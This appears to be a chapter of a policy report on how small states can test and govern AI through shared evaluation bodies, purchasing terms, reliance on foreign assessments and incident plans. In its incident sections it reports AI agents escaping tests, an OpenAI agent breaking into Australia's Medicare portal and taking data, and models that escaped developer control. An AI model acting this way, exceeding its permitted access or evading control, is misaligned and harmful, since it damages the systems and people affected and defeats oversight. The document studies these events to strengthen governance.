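The Office can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts, whom the European Commission appointed on 1 June 2026. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's rules, which are a useful template for other groups. Each EU country gets one to three experts, if someone qualified applies. The same rule covers the countries outside the EU that belong to its single market, so Iceland and Norway have one each. Experts serve for two years, can be reappointed, and may not work for a developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence.

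The panel advises on how to test models and which ones carry the greatest risks. A majority of its members can send the Office a formal warning, called a qualified alert, and the Office then has two weeks to decide what to do. The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a developer if a third of the members agree. The European Commission says the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models that had escaped their developers' control.

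National regulators can also ask the panel for help. The Office decides within two weeks of receiving a request with all the information it wants. If it agrees, the Commission assigns three experts, but the two-week limit does not cover that step. The request must concern enforcement of the AI Act, so a health ministry that only wants a second opinion before buying an AI note-taker would not qualify.

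### What Estonia, Malta and Luxembourg gain and give up

The three countries gain a regulator that can fine a company worth a trillion dollars. None of them could credibly threaten such a fine alone, because a developer would lose very little by leaving a market as small as Malta's. They also share the cost of specialists whom each country would struggle to hire on its own.

Small states have more experts on the panel than their populations would suggest. Estonia, Malta and Luxembourg have one each, while Germany, with about 60 times as many people as Estonia, has three. But the experts serve in a personal capacity and sign a declaration of confidentiality. When the Commission obtains a developer's documents for the panel, only the experts assigned to that task can read them, and only for a limited time. The Maltese expert may therefore know that a model is dangerous and be unable to tell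 anyone in Malta's government. The government has to rely on the AI Board, where every member state has a seat. The Office must inform the Board before acting on an alert.

The three mostly give up control over priorities and timing. They cannot order the Office to test a model in Estonian or Maltese, and the Office may refuse a request for help if it has too many others. They also cannot fine the developer of a general-purpose model, because the Commission does that. This is a good trade for a country of one million, which could hardly have used these powers.

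A small state still needs its own staff under this bargain. The Office supervises an AI product if the same company makes both the product and the model inside it. National authorities supervise most other AI products. If a local supplier had built the benefits assistant from the earlier example on an American model, Estonia would have to supervise the assistant and the Office would supervise the model.

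States outside the EU can copy the panel's rules much more easily than the Office's power. Developers comply with the Office partly because they want to sell to the EU's 450 million people. Six states the size of Estonia would have about eight million people between them, so their joint institute would have to get most of its access by agreement with developers.

### Regional plans elsewhere

Several other regions have discussed sharing AI expertise, but none of them has a working body that tests frontier models for its members.

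| Region | What exists in December 2026 | Shared evaluation body |
|---|---|---|
| Caribbean Community (CARICOM) | A task force's recommendations | On paper only |
| Pacific Islands Forum | Agreed principles; a governance framework due for consideration in 2027 | Not yet proposed in detail |
| Indian Ocean Commission | A former minister's suggestion | On paper only |
| ASEAN | A declaration and a chosen city for the secretariat | A network on paper, with no published tests |
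| Nordic-Baltic states | A working centre that promotes AI use | None |

The Caribbean has done the most thinking about shared evaluation. The Caribbean AI Task Force's *Final Report* (2026) found that CARICOM is the only major regional bloc without a collective agreement on AI, and that none of its members has a binding AI law. It recommends common minimum standards for buying public-sector AI, and testing systems before governments use them to see whether they work equally well across Caribbean languages and dialects. These are sensible subjects for a shared body because foreign institutes are unlikely to cover them.

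The proposals for who should do this work have changed a little. The Caribbean AI Task Force's interim report (2025) called for shared oversight mechanisms, and its slides from the following April (2026) called for regional bodies that pool regulatory talent. In its final report, the task force prefers to strengthen an existing regional body, and not necessarily create a new one, which would save money and time. One candidate might be the Eastern Caribbean Telecommunications Authority, which already advises several island governments on telecoms. But the final report deliberately gives no costs or budget, so finance ministers have nothing to approve yet. At the report's launch in July, the task force's chair, Craig Ramlal, called regional collaboration the minimum viable scale, according to the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian's *Caribbean launches regional AI framework to guide digital future*.

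Pacific Islands Forum leaders endorsed their first common position on AI at their meeting in Palau (Ligaiula, 2026). The position calls for human oversight and the protection of Pacific languages, but it does not set up a body to check either. The Forum has created a pooled institution before. In 2025 its leaders signed a treaty for the Pacific Resilience Facility, which gives communities small grants to prepare for climate change. Australia is the largest contributor, with $100 million, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Australia unites with Pacific leaders on regional priorities*. Australia also has its own AI safety institute, so it would be the obvious country to lead a similar body for AI.

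Mohamed Shareef, a former Maldivian minister, suggested in GovInsider that small islands bargain collectively through the Indian Ocean Commission, CARICOM and the Pacific Islands Forum. The Maldives is not a member of the Commission. France is a member because of Réunion, and it has an evaluation institute that could lead the evaluation work.

ASEAN's leaders declared in October 2025 that they would establish an AI safety network. They left its operating rules and funding to ministers, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*. In January 2026, the ministers agreed to put the secretariat in Kuala Lumpur (Bernama's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur* (2026)). The network is meant to share knowledge, coordinate research and support safeguards, so it may never test models itself.

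The Nordic and Baltic countries have the most to build on. In June 2026 the Nordic-Baltic Prime Ministers (2026) promised to develop "shared and secure AI capabilities", though they did not mention a body to evaluate them. Five national organisations in the region already run New Nordics AI, but its purpose is to increase the use of AI (Nordic Innovation's *New Nordic-Baltic AI center launched*). A centre that promotes AI should not also be responsible for warning people about it. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, is a better candidate to lead a shared evaluation body. According to Simula's *State of AI in Norway* (2026), the centre tested 21 language models for Norwegian conditions and reviewed developers' safety documents.

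Some researchers want states to pool far more than evaluators. In *Access is Not Safety*, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey (2026) propose that mid-sized economies such as Sweden build frontier models together, because a country that only has access to a model cannot influence how the developer trains it. Evaluators who only have access cannot influence training either. But Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey concede that Europe has only about a tenth of the working AI computing power of the United States. A state of one million people could join such a project only as a very junior partner, and it would still need someone to test the resulting model.

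### Sharing the bill

Suppose a joint institute has fixed costs of €4 million a year, enough for roughly 20 people and their computing. Each member adds another €0.3 million for tests in its own language and an official at home who can use the findings. With *n* members paying equal shares, each pays, in millions of euros:

4 ÷ *n* + 0.3

One state alone would pay €4.3 million a year, and each of six would pay about €0.97 million. The saving comes entirely from splitting the fixed costs, so each new member adds less to it than the last. A second state would cut the first state's share by €2 million a year, while a seventh would cut each existing member's share by less than €0.1 million.

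These figures are invented, but one real budget suggests how much governments are willing to pay. The Nordic Council of Ministers gave New Nordics AI about €4 million for three years (Werner, 2025, *Nordic Council of Ministers Approves €4 Million for Nordic-Baltic AI Center*). That is about €1.3 million a year, a third of the fixed costs in the example, and it came from a much richer group than most small states could assemble.

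Equal shares are hard on poor members. Each member could instead pay its own €0.3 million and split the fixed costs with the others in proportion to national income. The table shows what six states would then pay, in millions of euros a year.

| Member | National income | All six stay | The two poorest leave | The two richest leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €150 billion | 2.30 | 2.48 | – |
| B | €60 billion | 1.10 | 1.17 | – |
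| C | €40 billion | 0.83 | 0.88 | 2.08 |
| D | €25 billion | 0.63 | 0.66 | 1.41 |
| E | €15 billion | 0.50 | – | 0.97 |
| F | €10 billion | 0.43 | – | 0.74 |

With equal shares, any two withdrawals would raise the bill for each of the other four states from €0.97 million to €1.30 million. With shares based on income, the effect would depend heavily on which states left. Losing E and F would barely change the others' bills, but if A and B left, C's bill would rise to 2.5 times its original amount. C might then leave too, and D would face an even larger increase.

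The agreement should therefore require notice. If departing members had to keep paying their share of the fixed costs for a year, A and B would still owe €2.8 million between them, and the others would have time to find a new member or cut staff. The host country should give at least two years' notice, because the institute would lose its building and perhaps its computers. The members should keep a copy of the test code in a second country from the start. A departing member should return or destroy confidential files but keep any tests it wrote and the right to use the shared ones.

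### Votes and urgent tests

Member A pays about 40% of the total in this example and may resent having one vote in six. The members could require each budget decision to be supported by four states that together pay at least half the money. A could not block a budget alone, but it could with B, C or D. The four smaller members together pay only 41%, so they would need A or B to pass one. One vote each is simpler for choosing ordinary tests, and probably good enough.

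Urgent tests need a lower threshold. The EU panel requires a third of its members to seek information and a majority to issue a warning, which is sensible because looking into a problem does less harm than a false alarm. In a group of six, any two members could order an urgent test, and the institute's head could start one without asking anyone. The panel's two-week deadlines would be too slow for urgent tests, but a group this small could require an answer within 48 hours.

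Each member should also be guaranteed some of the institute's time for its own questions, say four weeks a year, which the other members cannot vote away. Otherwise the institute may spend all its time on what most members care about, and the state with the least common language will get nothing for its money.

### Confidential results and publication

A developer that shares secrets with six governments has to worry about the one with the weakest protection. By the task force's count, for example, 11 of CARICOM's 15 members have passed a data protection law, but several of those laws are not fully in force, and Dominica, Haiti and Montserrat have no national law. Freedom of information laws also vary, and a journalist could request a file in whichever country makes it easiest.

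The institute can reduce this problem by keeping the detailed records on its own computers and sending the members only its conclusions. A minister needs to know that somebody got past a model's safeguards and which services are at risk, but does not need the prompts that did it. Only the people working on a test should see the full file, as in the EU panel. Unlike the panel, the institute should be required to tell every member its conclusion on the same day, and its contracts with developers should allow this. If a developer refuses, the members should know before the test begins that they may not hear the result.

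The EU panel publishes its members' names and declarations of interest. It also publishes its opinions, except where they would reveal trade secrets, confidential business information or the "strategic interests of the Union". The last exception is vague enough to cover almost any embarrassing result. A shared institute could instead publish a summary of every test within 60 days unless a majority votes to delay it and gives a reason in writing. No single member should have a veto, since the member with the closest ties to the developer would be the most likely to use it.

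### Staff and free riders

A 20-person institute would work better with a permanent core of 14 and one person on loan from each of the six members than with its entire staff on two-year loans from their governments. If everyone were on loan, ten people would leave every year and the rest would spend much of their time training replacements. With six staggered two-year loans, three people would go home each year with new skills, and each country would have someone who knows whom to call. Like the EU panel, the institute could also keep a reserve list of qualified experts who missed out on a place, which would make it quicker to replace someone who resigns.

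A member can take advantage of the others by no longer paying but still reading the published summaries, or by paying but closing its own evaluation unit. The first is tolerable. Members should not withhold warnings as punishment, because sharing them takes almost no effort and a neighbour's hacked power grid may be connected to one's own. They can reserve the votes, the guaranteed weeks and the tests in national languages for those who pay.

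A member that closes its own evaluation unit mostly harms itself, because it then has nobody at home who can act on what the shared institute finds. The members could require each state to name at least one official who has helped run a shared test in the past year. A state that could not would lose its vote on the test programme until it sent someone to help run one.

### When one member has a powerful friend

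The most serious objection to a shared body is that its members' interests may conflict. One member may have a defence pact with the United States, a large Chinese investor or its own agreement with a developer. It could then learn things from that partner that it is not allowed to share, or oppose a test that would embarrass the partner. The other members may also suspect it of giving their results to the partner.

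After the Pacific Islands Forum's 2024 meeting, officials removed a reference to Taiwan from the leaders' statement under pressure from China, and the leaders restored the wording in 2025, according to RNZ (2025). Solomon Islands, the 2025 host, barred most outside partners from attending, and critics accused it of acting for Beijing (Taipei Times, 2025). Solomon Islands has a security agreement with China, while Palau, which hosted in 2026, relies on the United States for its defence. In a shared evaluation body, the two could disagree over whether to test a Chinese open-weight model that several islands use, or over what to say about the result.

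A member's close ties can also help the group. A member close to Washington might get an early warning that nobody else would, and might be allowed to share a summary. Australia's agreement with Anthropic already provides for joint evaluations, which no Pacific island state could get alone. The other members would benefit if Australia led, as long as they did not treat its judgement as their own.

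Some rules would limit the harm. Members should disclose their agreements with developers and foreign institutes, at least to one another. Technical staff, not ministers, should choose the methods and write the findings. A member with a direct interest in a result should not vote on whether to publish it, and the others should be free to run the test without that member. These rules cannot make a government share intelligence it has promised to keep secret.

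The objection that members have divided loyalties matters more for some evaluations than for others. Palau and Solomon Islands have much the same interest in whether a health chatbot gives safe advice in local languages, and neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to care. They are much less likely to cooperate on testing how useful a model is for cyberattacks. A divided group should therefore start with products its members buy, and let members that trust one another do more sensitive work in a smaller group. It should also avoid depending on funding from the member with the strongest outside ties, because that member has the best alternative if it leaves.

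## Turning findings into rules, purchasing terms and incident response

A government that has a test result, from its own team or a shared institute, still has to get somebody to act on it. Suppose the unit in the earlier example retests the hospital's AI note-taker after an update and finds that it left out an allergy in four of 200 consultations. The true rate is probably between 0.8% and 5%, and a single omission could kill a patient. The hospital bought the note-taker from a local supplier, which built it on an American company's model. The state can put pressure on the supplier, the hospital or the American company. The table starts with the options that give the state the most leverage for the least effort, though the effort estimates are rough.

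| Instrument | Who has to comply | Effort | When it works | When a vendor can ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing terms | Suppliers to public bodies | Weeks | Before the buyer signs | The buyer is tiny or has no other supplier |
| Guidance from a regulator | Licensed banks, hospitals and utilities | Weeks | The regulator already inspects them | It has no licence and its customers don't insist |
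| Foreign standards | Whoever the state chooses | Months | The vendor already meets the standard elsewhere | It can offer a cheaper version outside the standard's home market |
| Duties on deployers | Organisations that use AI | A year or more | They have staff and property in the country | Its customers don't pass the demands on |
| Duties on developers | Companies that train models | Years | The company earns a lot there, or the duty costs it little | It has no office or assets in the country |

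### Purchasing terms

The hospital's next contract could require:

- a maximum rate of missing allergies, and the right to stop paying if a retest exceeds it
- 14 days' notice when the supplier plans to change the model, and notice within a day when the developer changes it without warning
- test access and logs for the evaluation unit
- notice within 24 hours of any serious failure, including failures at other customers
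- the right to switch the product off without a penalty

The maximum rate has to be testable. To show with 95% confidence that the note-taker misses fewer than 1% of allergies, the unit would need about 300 consultations with no omissions. Testing a limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000, more than a small team could check after every update.

Japan has gone further than most countries in using purchases this way. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes a Japanese guideline under which ministries fill in check sheets when they buy generative AI. Ministries verify a product before release and again after a major update to the model. Companies have to meet the guideline to sell to the government, but it is not a law and does not cover other companies.

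Japan's government is a far bigger customer than the hospital. If the hospital pays €300,000 a year and can withhold 10% for a failed test, the supplier risks losing €30,000. That could matter to a local company, but it would be too little to matter to the American developer. The hospital should therefore make the local supplier responsible for the whole product, including the model it did not build. The supplier may charge more for the risk, and strict terms may leave the hospital with no bidders. Purchasing terms also don't cover free chatbots that doctors use without a contract.

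### Guidance to banks, hospitals and utilities

The health ministry could write to every hospital within days, telling doctors to check the allergy field before they sign a note. This would protect patients while the supplier looks for the fault. Private hospitals would probably comply if the ministry can inspect them or suspend their licences.

The best evidence that such guidance works is from banking. Schwab and colleagues found five documents on AI in financial services, none of them a statute. Four of them contain 15 of the study's 55 enforceable recommendations. In the United Arab Emirates, for example, the central bank's guidance calls for qualified outsiders to review AI suppliers' cybersecurity every year. An expert told the researchers that banks treat the guidance as law because they could lose their licence for ignoring it.

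Guidance can also work when it isn't backed by a licence. According to another expert in the study, Chile's consumer agency recommended that companies be open about their use of AI. Businesses resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves as AI. A market smaller than Chile's, which has about 20 million people, might have less effect on products designed abroad.

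Small states have particular difficulty governing the AI that banks use, because foreign groups often own the banks. Swedish groups own Estonia's two largest banks, so managers in Stockholm may choose the AI system that an Estonian customer deals with. The Estonian supervisor can question the local bank, but raising the problem with the Swedish supervisor may be more effective.

Older reporting rules may also miss failures specific to AI. A bank may have to report fraud, a data breach or an outage, but an AI adviser that gives thousands of customers bad advice may cause none of these. The regulator can fix this by adding serious AI errors to the list of incidents that must be reported. Israel's money-laundering authority similarly told businesses to report suspicions arising from the use of generative AI or deepfakes.

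### Foreign standards and duties on deployers

Adopting a foreign standard saves a small state most of the drafting, and a vendor that already complies elsewhere has little reason to object. But certification may not cover what the state cares about. ISO/IEC 42001 certification, for example, covers how an organisation manages AI, so a certified company could still sell a note-taker that misses allergies mentioned in Estonian.

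The vendor may also reserve its full safety documents for larger markets. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that a developer can sell the same model everywhere but give those documents only to customers in the European Union. Others reply that most of the measures in the EU's code of practice for these models are changes to the model itself, which would benefit users everywhere. Either way, a small state outside the EU can get some of the benefit by asking for the documents the vendor has already prepared for Europe.

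Duties on deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, are easier to enforce than duties on vendors because a deployer such as a hospital cannot leave the country. A law could require hospitals to test AI tools before use, retest them after updates and report serious errors. A vendor can ignore that law, but it will find it harder to ignore a hospital that needs its help to avoid a fine.

Such a law can be hard on small organisations. A clinic with four doctors cannot test an AI note-taker, and if 40 clinics use the same product, testing it 40 times would be wasteful. The evaluation unit could test it once and publish the result, and the law could let clinics rely on that result if they use the same version and settings.

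### Duties on developers

A small state can pass a law that binds OpenAI or Anthropic, but it will struggle to enforce it. It cannot easily collect a fine from a company with no local assets, and if it blocks the company's models, its own hospitals and businesses suffer first. EU members can leave most of this enforcement to the EU AI Office.

A state outside the EU should ask for things that take the developer almost no effort. It could require a named emergency contact and a copy of any incident report that the developer sends to the AI Office about an event affecting the country. It could penalize violations by banning the developer from government contracts, which it can do without a foreign court. The state could also rely on an existing definition of a powerful model. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, while Korea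 sets the figure at 10²⁶ and adds two other conditions. A third threshold would only make compliance harder, so the state could apply its duties to any model the EU already covers.

Schwab and colleagues found very few binding duties on developers when they searched for rules on general-purpose AI in the EU and 19 countries and territories, excluding the United States and China, as of 30 July 2026. The search covered four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, banning and monitoring dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. An AI model proposed most of the classifications, and researchers checked each one against the original text. Outside experts then reviewed the results for each place.

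The search found 101 documents with 382 relevant provisions, of which only 85 (22%) were binding law in force. The EU and Brazil had more than half of these, and ten of the twenty jurisdictions had none. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation, six were binding. Eleven jurisdictions had a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU AI Office could act on what it found. The paper's abstract overstates slightly when it says that no jurisdiction outside the EU makes developers evaluate their models, because the paper's results list a Korean law that does.

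Only two of the twenty, Singapore and Switzerland, have fewer than ten million people, and neither has fewer than five million. Singapore has 13 documents with 27 provisions, mostly guidance and testing methods, while Switzerland has one document and, according to an expert reviewer, relies on the reach of EU law. The study is a good guide to what larger countries have written down, but because it looked only at texts, it cannot show what works in a country of one million or whether anyone follows the rules.

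### Borrowing assessments, as medicines regulators do

Medicines regulators have long used each other's work. A full review of a new drug needs chemists, toxicologists, statisticians and doctors, and few small countries employ them all. They use regulatory reliance instead, which means using another authority's assessment as a basis for one's own decision while remaining responsible for that decision. It usually works like this:

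1. The small authority publishes a list of the regulators it trusts.
2. A company applies with proof that one of them has approved the drug, ideally with the full assessment.
3. The authority checks that the product is the same one, with the same ingredients, strength and factory.
4. It considers what is different at home, such as whether the drug keeps in a hot climate.
5. It makes its own decision and records the reasons.
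6. It watches for side effects, and looks again if the trusted regulator changes or withdraws its approval.

Singapore's quickest route for approving a medicine requires prior approval from at least two trusted regulators, which reduces the risk of copying one regulator's mistake. CARICOM members share much of the work through the Caribbean Regulatory System, part of the region's public health agency. It mainly reviews generic medicines that a trusted regulator has already approved and recommends the suitable ones, but each government still decides whether to allow them. A related network collects reports of side effects and of fake or substandard medicines, so countries can learn of problems found elsewhere in the region.

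Small states have no trusted foreign approval of AI models to rely on. Britain's AI Security Institute publishes findings about models but does not license them, and the EU AI Office does not approve models before release. Two institutes may also test different versions of a model with different tools, which makes their results hard to compare.

Models also change far more easily than drugs. A manufacturer generally needs permission to change a medicine's formula or factory, while Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026 without changing its name. This makes Step 3 the hardest to copy, since an official can check a factory's address but often can't tell which version of a model is in use. Step 4 matters more for models than for drugs, because a model's safeguards may be weaker in another language, while a drug works in much the same way in Kingston and London.

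A small state can still borrow individual findings. For each one, the unit could write a single page with the question, the source, the model version, the test date, the local differences it checked and the decision. The page should expire after six months, or sooner if the model changes or the source corrects its result. The unit should accept evidence of danger more readily than evidence of safety. If a British test finds that a model helps with a dangerous request in English, the unit can assume the problem exists at home until someone shows otherwise, but if the model refuses, the unit still has to try the request in the national language.

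### Where governments are least prepared

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses how ready 24 countries are for the risks of frontier AI. The conference is based in Beijing, and researchers at Chinese institutions wrote most of the report. The report uses public information up to 31 August 2026 to answer 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. It combines the answers into 22 indicators and grades each country on every indicator from S, the highest, to D. It counts an S or an A as a "relatively stable" arrangement.

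About two-thirds of the countries had stable arrangements for monitoring risks, but only around 40% had them for responding to emergencies. About a quarter had them for reporting incidents and near misses, and fewer than 30% for warning other countries and holding joint exercises. The sample had only 24 countries, so small differences between these figures mean little.

Singapore is the only country in the sample with fewer than ten million people. The grading would also treat some small states unfairly, because an A for incident reporting requires a reporting channel, a legal duty to report and a public record of a real AI incident since 2024. A country with the first two but no incidents cannot get an A. For emergency response, however, either an exercise or a real incident counts. A small state could get an A with a written plan that covers AI, clear coordination between agencies and one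 exercise, which a team of two could manage by working with the national cybersecurity agency.

### What Australia's inbox can teach

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly left their tests and acted on real systems. Schwab and colleagues note that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in ten test runs. Chee (2026) reports in *S’pore asks AI firms for full transparency after Australian government hack* that after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July, Anthropic, Meta and Google said their AI had also hacked other organisations.

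The most useful case for an official is in Australia, because the government published almost 100 pages of its messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct what happened. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent running without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and took public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

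OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of runs. On 10 September, at 2:42am in Canberra, the company emailed an address for public tip-offs at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and it confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email.

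OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least 29 more to report it, and the Australian government then took nine days to tell its own leaders. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long. The company later told a parliamentary inquiry that its first responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). A small state has little control over how long a company takes to find and report a breach, but it could probably cut the nine days to one, since the officials who need to know may all be able to call each other directly.

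### The first hour, day and week

The procedure below is a suggestion for a state the size of the one in the example. It covers an outside agent breaking into a public system and a failure in an AI product the government uses.

| | First hour | First day | First week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call | The cybersecurity agency's duty officer, the system's owner and an AI evaluator | The minister's office, a government lawyer and a larger institute | Someone independent to review the response |
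| Switch off | The AI's accounts, access keys and power to change records | Other services with the same flaw or the same model | Nothing new; restore services one at a time after a retest |
| Ask the vendor | Is it still running? Stop it and keep every record | Which model and version? What did it read, change or copy? Who else is affected? | The full logs, the cause, the repair and proof that it deleted any copied data |
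| Notify | The head of the affected service | The data protection authority if personal data are involved, and operators of similar systems | The people affected, parliament, the public and partner countries |

The procedure starts with a phone number that someone answers at all hours, because the next warning may also arrive at night. A team of two cannot be on call all year, so the cybersecurity agency's duty officer should take the first call and have a list of AI specialists to contact. The government should give this number to every major developer and ask each for its own emergency number. The duty officer should call the developer's number to check any emailed warning, because a criminal could pretend to be OpenAI and ask for access to the damaged system.

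The duty officer also needs written authority to switch off certain services without asking a minister. If the benefits assistant appears to be giving out other people's details, shutting it down by mistake would mean a day of longer telephone queues, while waiting for permission could expose thousands more people. A hospital can go back to typed notes almost as easily. But disconnecting a control system on the electricity grid could cause a blackout, so the grid operator should make that decision.

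Staff should copy the logs before they repair or reinstall anything. The logs may be the only way to check the vendor's account, and some systems delete them after a few weeks. The team should also treat the warning as true while checking it. Services Australia spent five days confirming the flaw, and other agencies with similar portals could have used that time to look for it in their own systems.

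The most important questions for the vendor are the ones the state asks on the first day, though the answers may be incomplete. The state should ask what the company knows now and when it will give its next update, rather than wait for a finished report. It should also agree with the company on when to make the incident public. Australian officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready, and a small government with one press officer would have even less time to prepare.

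Legal deadlines for reporting incidents vary. India's cybersecurity agency asks for reports within six hours, Brazil's courts must report serious AI incidents within 72 hours, and EU law generally gives organisations 72 hours to report a breach of personal data. A state that has no deadline for AI incidents could start with 24 hours for a first notice and a week for a fuller one. It should rehearse the procedure once a year, preferably starting with an email sent in the middle of the night.

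### The call for faster warnings

On 13 October 2026, K. Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, said that Singapore and other countries had asked the major AI companies to tell governments about incidents as they happen. He cited the Australian case. Chee reports that the governments at one of the meetings included the United States, China, Estonia, Finland and Brunei, and that the companies included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Brunei has fewer than half a million people, so even a very small state can join such a request when a larger one organises it.

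Shanmugam said the companies had shown "an attitude of cooperation" but that the talks were "a work in progress". The next day, partly in response to his call, Anthropic promised to share information about incidents (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic signs MOU with Singapore on AI safety*).

Schwab and colleagues argue that a reporting duty needs a recipient, a triggering event, a deadline and a consequence for not reporting. Anthropic's promise has neither a deadline nor a consequence. Only three provisions in the study have both, two from the EU and one that covers Brazil's courts. Of the twenty jurisdictions studied, half have no reporting duty of their own, and only the EU legally requires developers to report serious incidents. No law in the study requires anyone to report a near miss. A 2025 law in California, which the study does not cover, requires large frontier developers to report critical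 safety incidents.

Even a strict reporting duty would have only partly helped Australia. If the law had required OpenAI to tell Australia within 24 hours of discovering the breach, the government would have learned of it about four weeks earlier. But the company did not discover the breach until some weeks after it happened, and the duty would not have shortened that delay. According to Chee, Tan Kiat How, a Singaporean minister of state, told parliament on 7 October that Singapore's organisations must put their own safeguards in place and not rely on attackers to announce themselves. A small state should support the call for faster warnings and also pay for someone to monitor its own networks.

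### Do small jurisdictions regulate faster?

In *When the framework doesn't fit*, Deasey-Weinstein, who leads the government's AI work in the Cayman Islands, a British territory of 89,000 people, argues that small places can turn findings into rules faster than large ones. She writes that Cayman can get every relevant decision-maker into one room, try an approach and improve it within months. It plans to use its financial regulator and ombudsman instead of creating a new body for AI. By contrast, the EU set aside about €1 billion to carry out its AI Act and still had to delay the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028. Only eight of its 27 members had named the contact points the law requires.

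The argument is plausible, and it fits the Nordic pandemic studies, in which small administrations adapted quickly. But Deasey-Weinstein describes what Cayman can do and gives no example of an AI rule it has finished. The EU is also an unusually slow comparison because 27 governments have to agree. Korea, with more than 50 million people, has passed an AI law and the detailed decree to implement it, while according to CARICOM's own task force, none of the bloc's members has a binding one. Some members may have decided they don't need one yet, so this does not prove that they are slow, but it suggests that a small population is not enough to produce laws quickly.

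Small governments can probably issue guidance faster than they can pass laws. A health minister who knows every hospital director can send out a warning about the note-taker in an afternoon, but a law requires consultation, as well as drafters and inspectors, who are scarce in a small state. Speed can also make mistakes more likely when the officials all know each other and none of them has tested the product. A government that issues guidance quickly should give it an end date, perhaps six months away, and ask the evaluation unit to check before then whether hospitals have followed it and whether patients' allergies now appear in their notes.

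## Limiting dependence on one ally or vendor

The hospital's contract, the health ministry's guidance and the incident plan all depend on the AI note-taker still having a model to run on. The American company that makes the model could withdraw it, either by choice or on the US government's orders. The company and the US government could also both be wrong about how safe the model is.

A state depends on a vendor's models if a service stops when the company closes the state's account, retires the model or raises the price beyond the budget. It depends on an ally's permission if another government can stop the service against the vendor's wishes, as the US directive did in June 2026. It depends on someone else's assessment of the risks if it believes a model is safe only because the developer or one allied institute reported that it was. Officials can overlook this third kind of dependence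 for years, because no service stops when the assessment is wrong.

In *Import Imperatives*, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace ranks the risks of buying AI from abroad by severity: a vendor may overcharge, a shortage of computing power may limit supply, or the exporter may cut the customer off. He warns against buying an expensive remedy for a small risk. A government that fears only price rises, for example, needs a second supplier rather than its own data centre.

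### A dependency audit

An audit lists what the government uses and evaluates. It then traces each item to its underlying model, the company that trained the model, the computers that run it, and whichever government can give that company orders. Two products with different names often use the same model.

Suppose the example state has launched its benefits assistant and now gets most of its AI from one American company, Vendor A. The table gives invented figures for how long each function would take to restore if the state had made no preparations. An official should replace them with estimates from the people who run each service.

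| Function or task | Runs on | Stops if Vendor A leaves? | Days to restore | Days if all American models go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits assistant | Vendor A | Yes | 40 | 70 |
| Hospital note-taker | Vendor A, through a local supplier | Yes | 30 | 60 |
| Court translation | Vendor A | Slows down | 5 | 15 |
| Government programmers' coding tool | Vendor A | Slows down | 3 | 10 |
| Transcripts of emergency calls | An open-weight model on state computers | No | 0 | 0 |
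| Search for flaws in the grid operator's software | Vendor A's restricted model | Yes | 60 | No equal substitute |
| Retests of the benefits assistant | Vendor A's testing platform | Yes | 15 | 15 |
| AI grading of test answers | Vendor A | Yes | 5 | 10 |
| Training for evaluators | Vendor A's free courses | Yes | 60 | 60 |
| Briefings on dangerous capabilities | Vendor A's system cards and one allied institute | No | 0 | 0 |

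Six of the ten would stop, but the damage depends on whether people can do the work by hand. Doctors can type their own notes, but the benefits office can go back to the telephone only if it has kept enough clerks. If the assistant answers 100,000 questions a year, about 11,000 would arrive in 40 days. Answering them at ten minutes each would take nine full-time clerks.

Some rows also depend on others. The 40 days needed to bring back the assistant include 15 to rebuild its test and five to check a new AI grader, because the office should not reopen the assistant on an untested model. If the evaluation unit had kept the questions and marking instructions on a government computer, rebuilding the test might take one day instead of 15, and the assistant could return after 26 days.

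The briefings look safe in this table because nothing would interrupt them, but nobody in this state would notice if their source were wrong. For evaluation tasks, the audit should therefore also cover who would notice such an error.

Suppliers tend to overestimate how fast they can change models, so the state should require them to demonstrate a switch. Once a year, on a quiet morning and after warning staff, it could turn off Vendor A's accounts for an hour. This will probably reveal dependencies that did not show up in questionnaires.

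### What the remedies cost

The prices below are rough, and assume that a week of a specialist's time costs €3,400.

| Remedy | Main costs | First year | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable tests | 4 weeks of work | €14,000 | Losing the tests along with the vendor |
| Training from outside the vendor | Course fees and travel | €20,000 | Seeing the risks only as the vendor does |
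| Two more allied institutes | 6 weeks of work, travel | €30,000 | One institute's mistakes or silence |
| A second supplier | 8 weeks of work, €30,000 in minimum fees | €57,000 | One vendor's withdrawal or price rise |
| An open-weight model kept ready | A server, electricity, 12 weeks of work | €125,000 | Any vendor's withdrawal, or an ally's order |
| A niche that others need | One specialist, for several years | €150,000 | Being easy to ignore |

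The whole list costs about €400,000, roughly as much as hiring two or three more evaluators. The first three remedies together cost €64,000 and are worth having even if nobody ever cuts the state off. Portable tests, for example, let the benefits office compare bids from rival suppliers.

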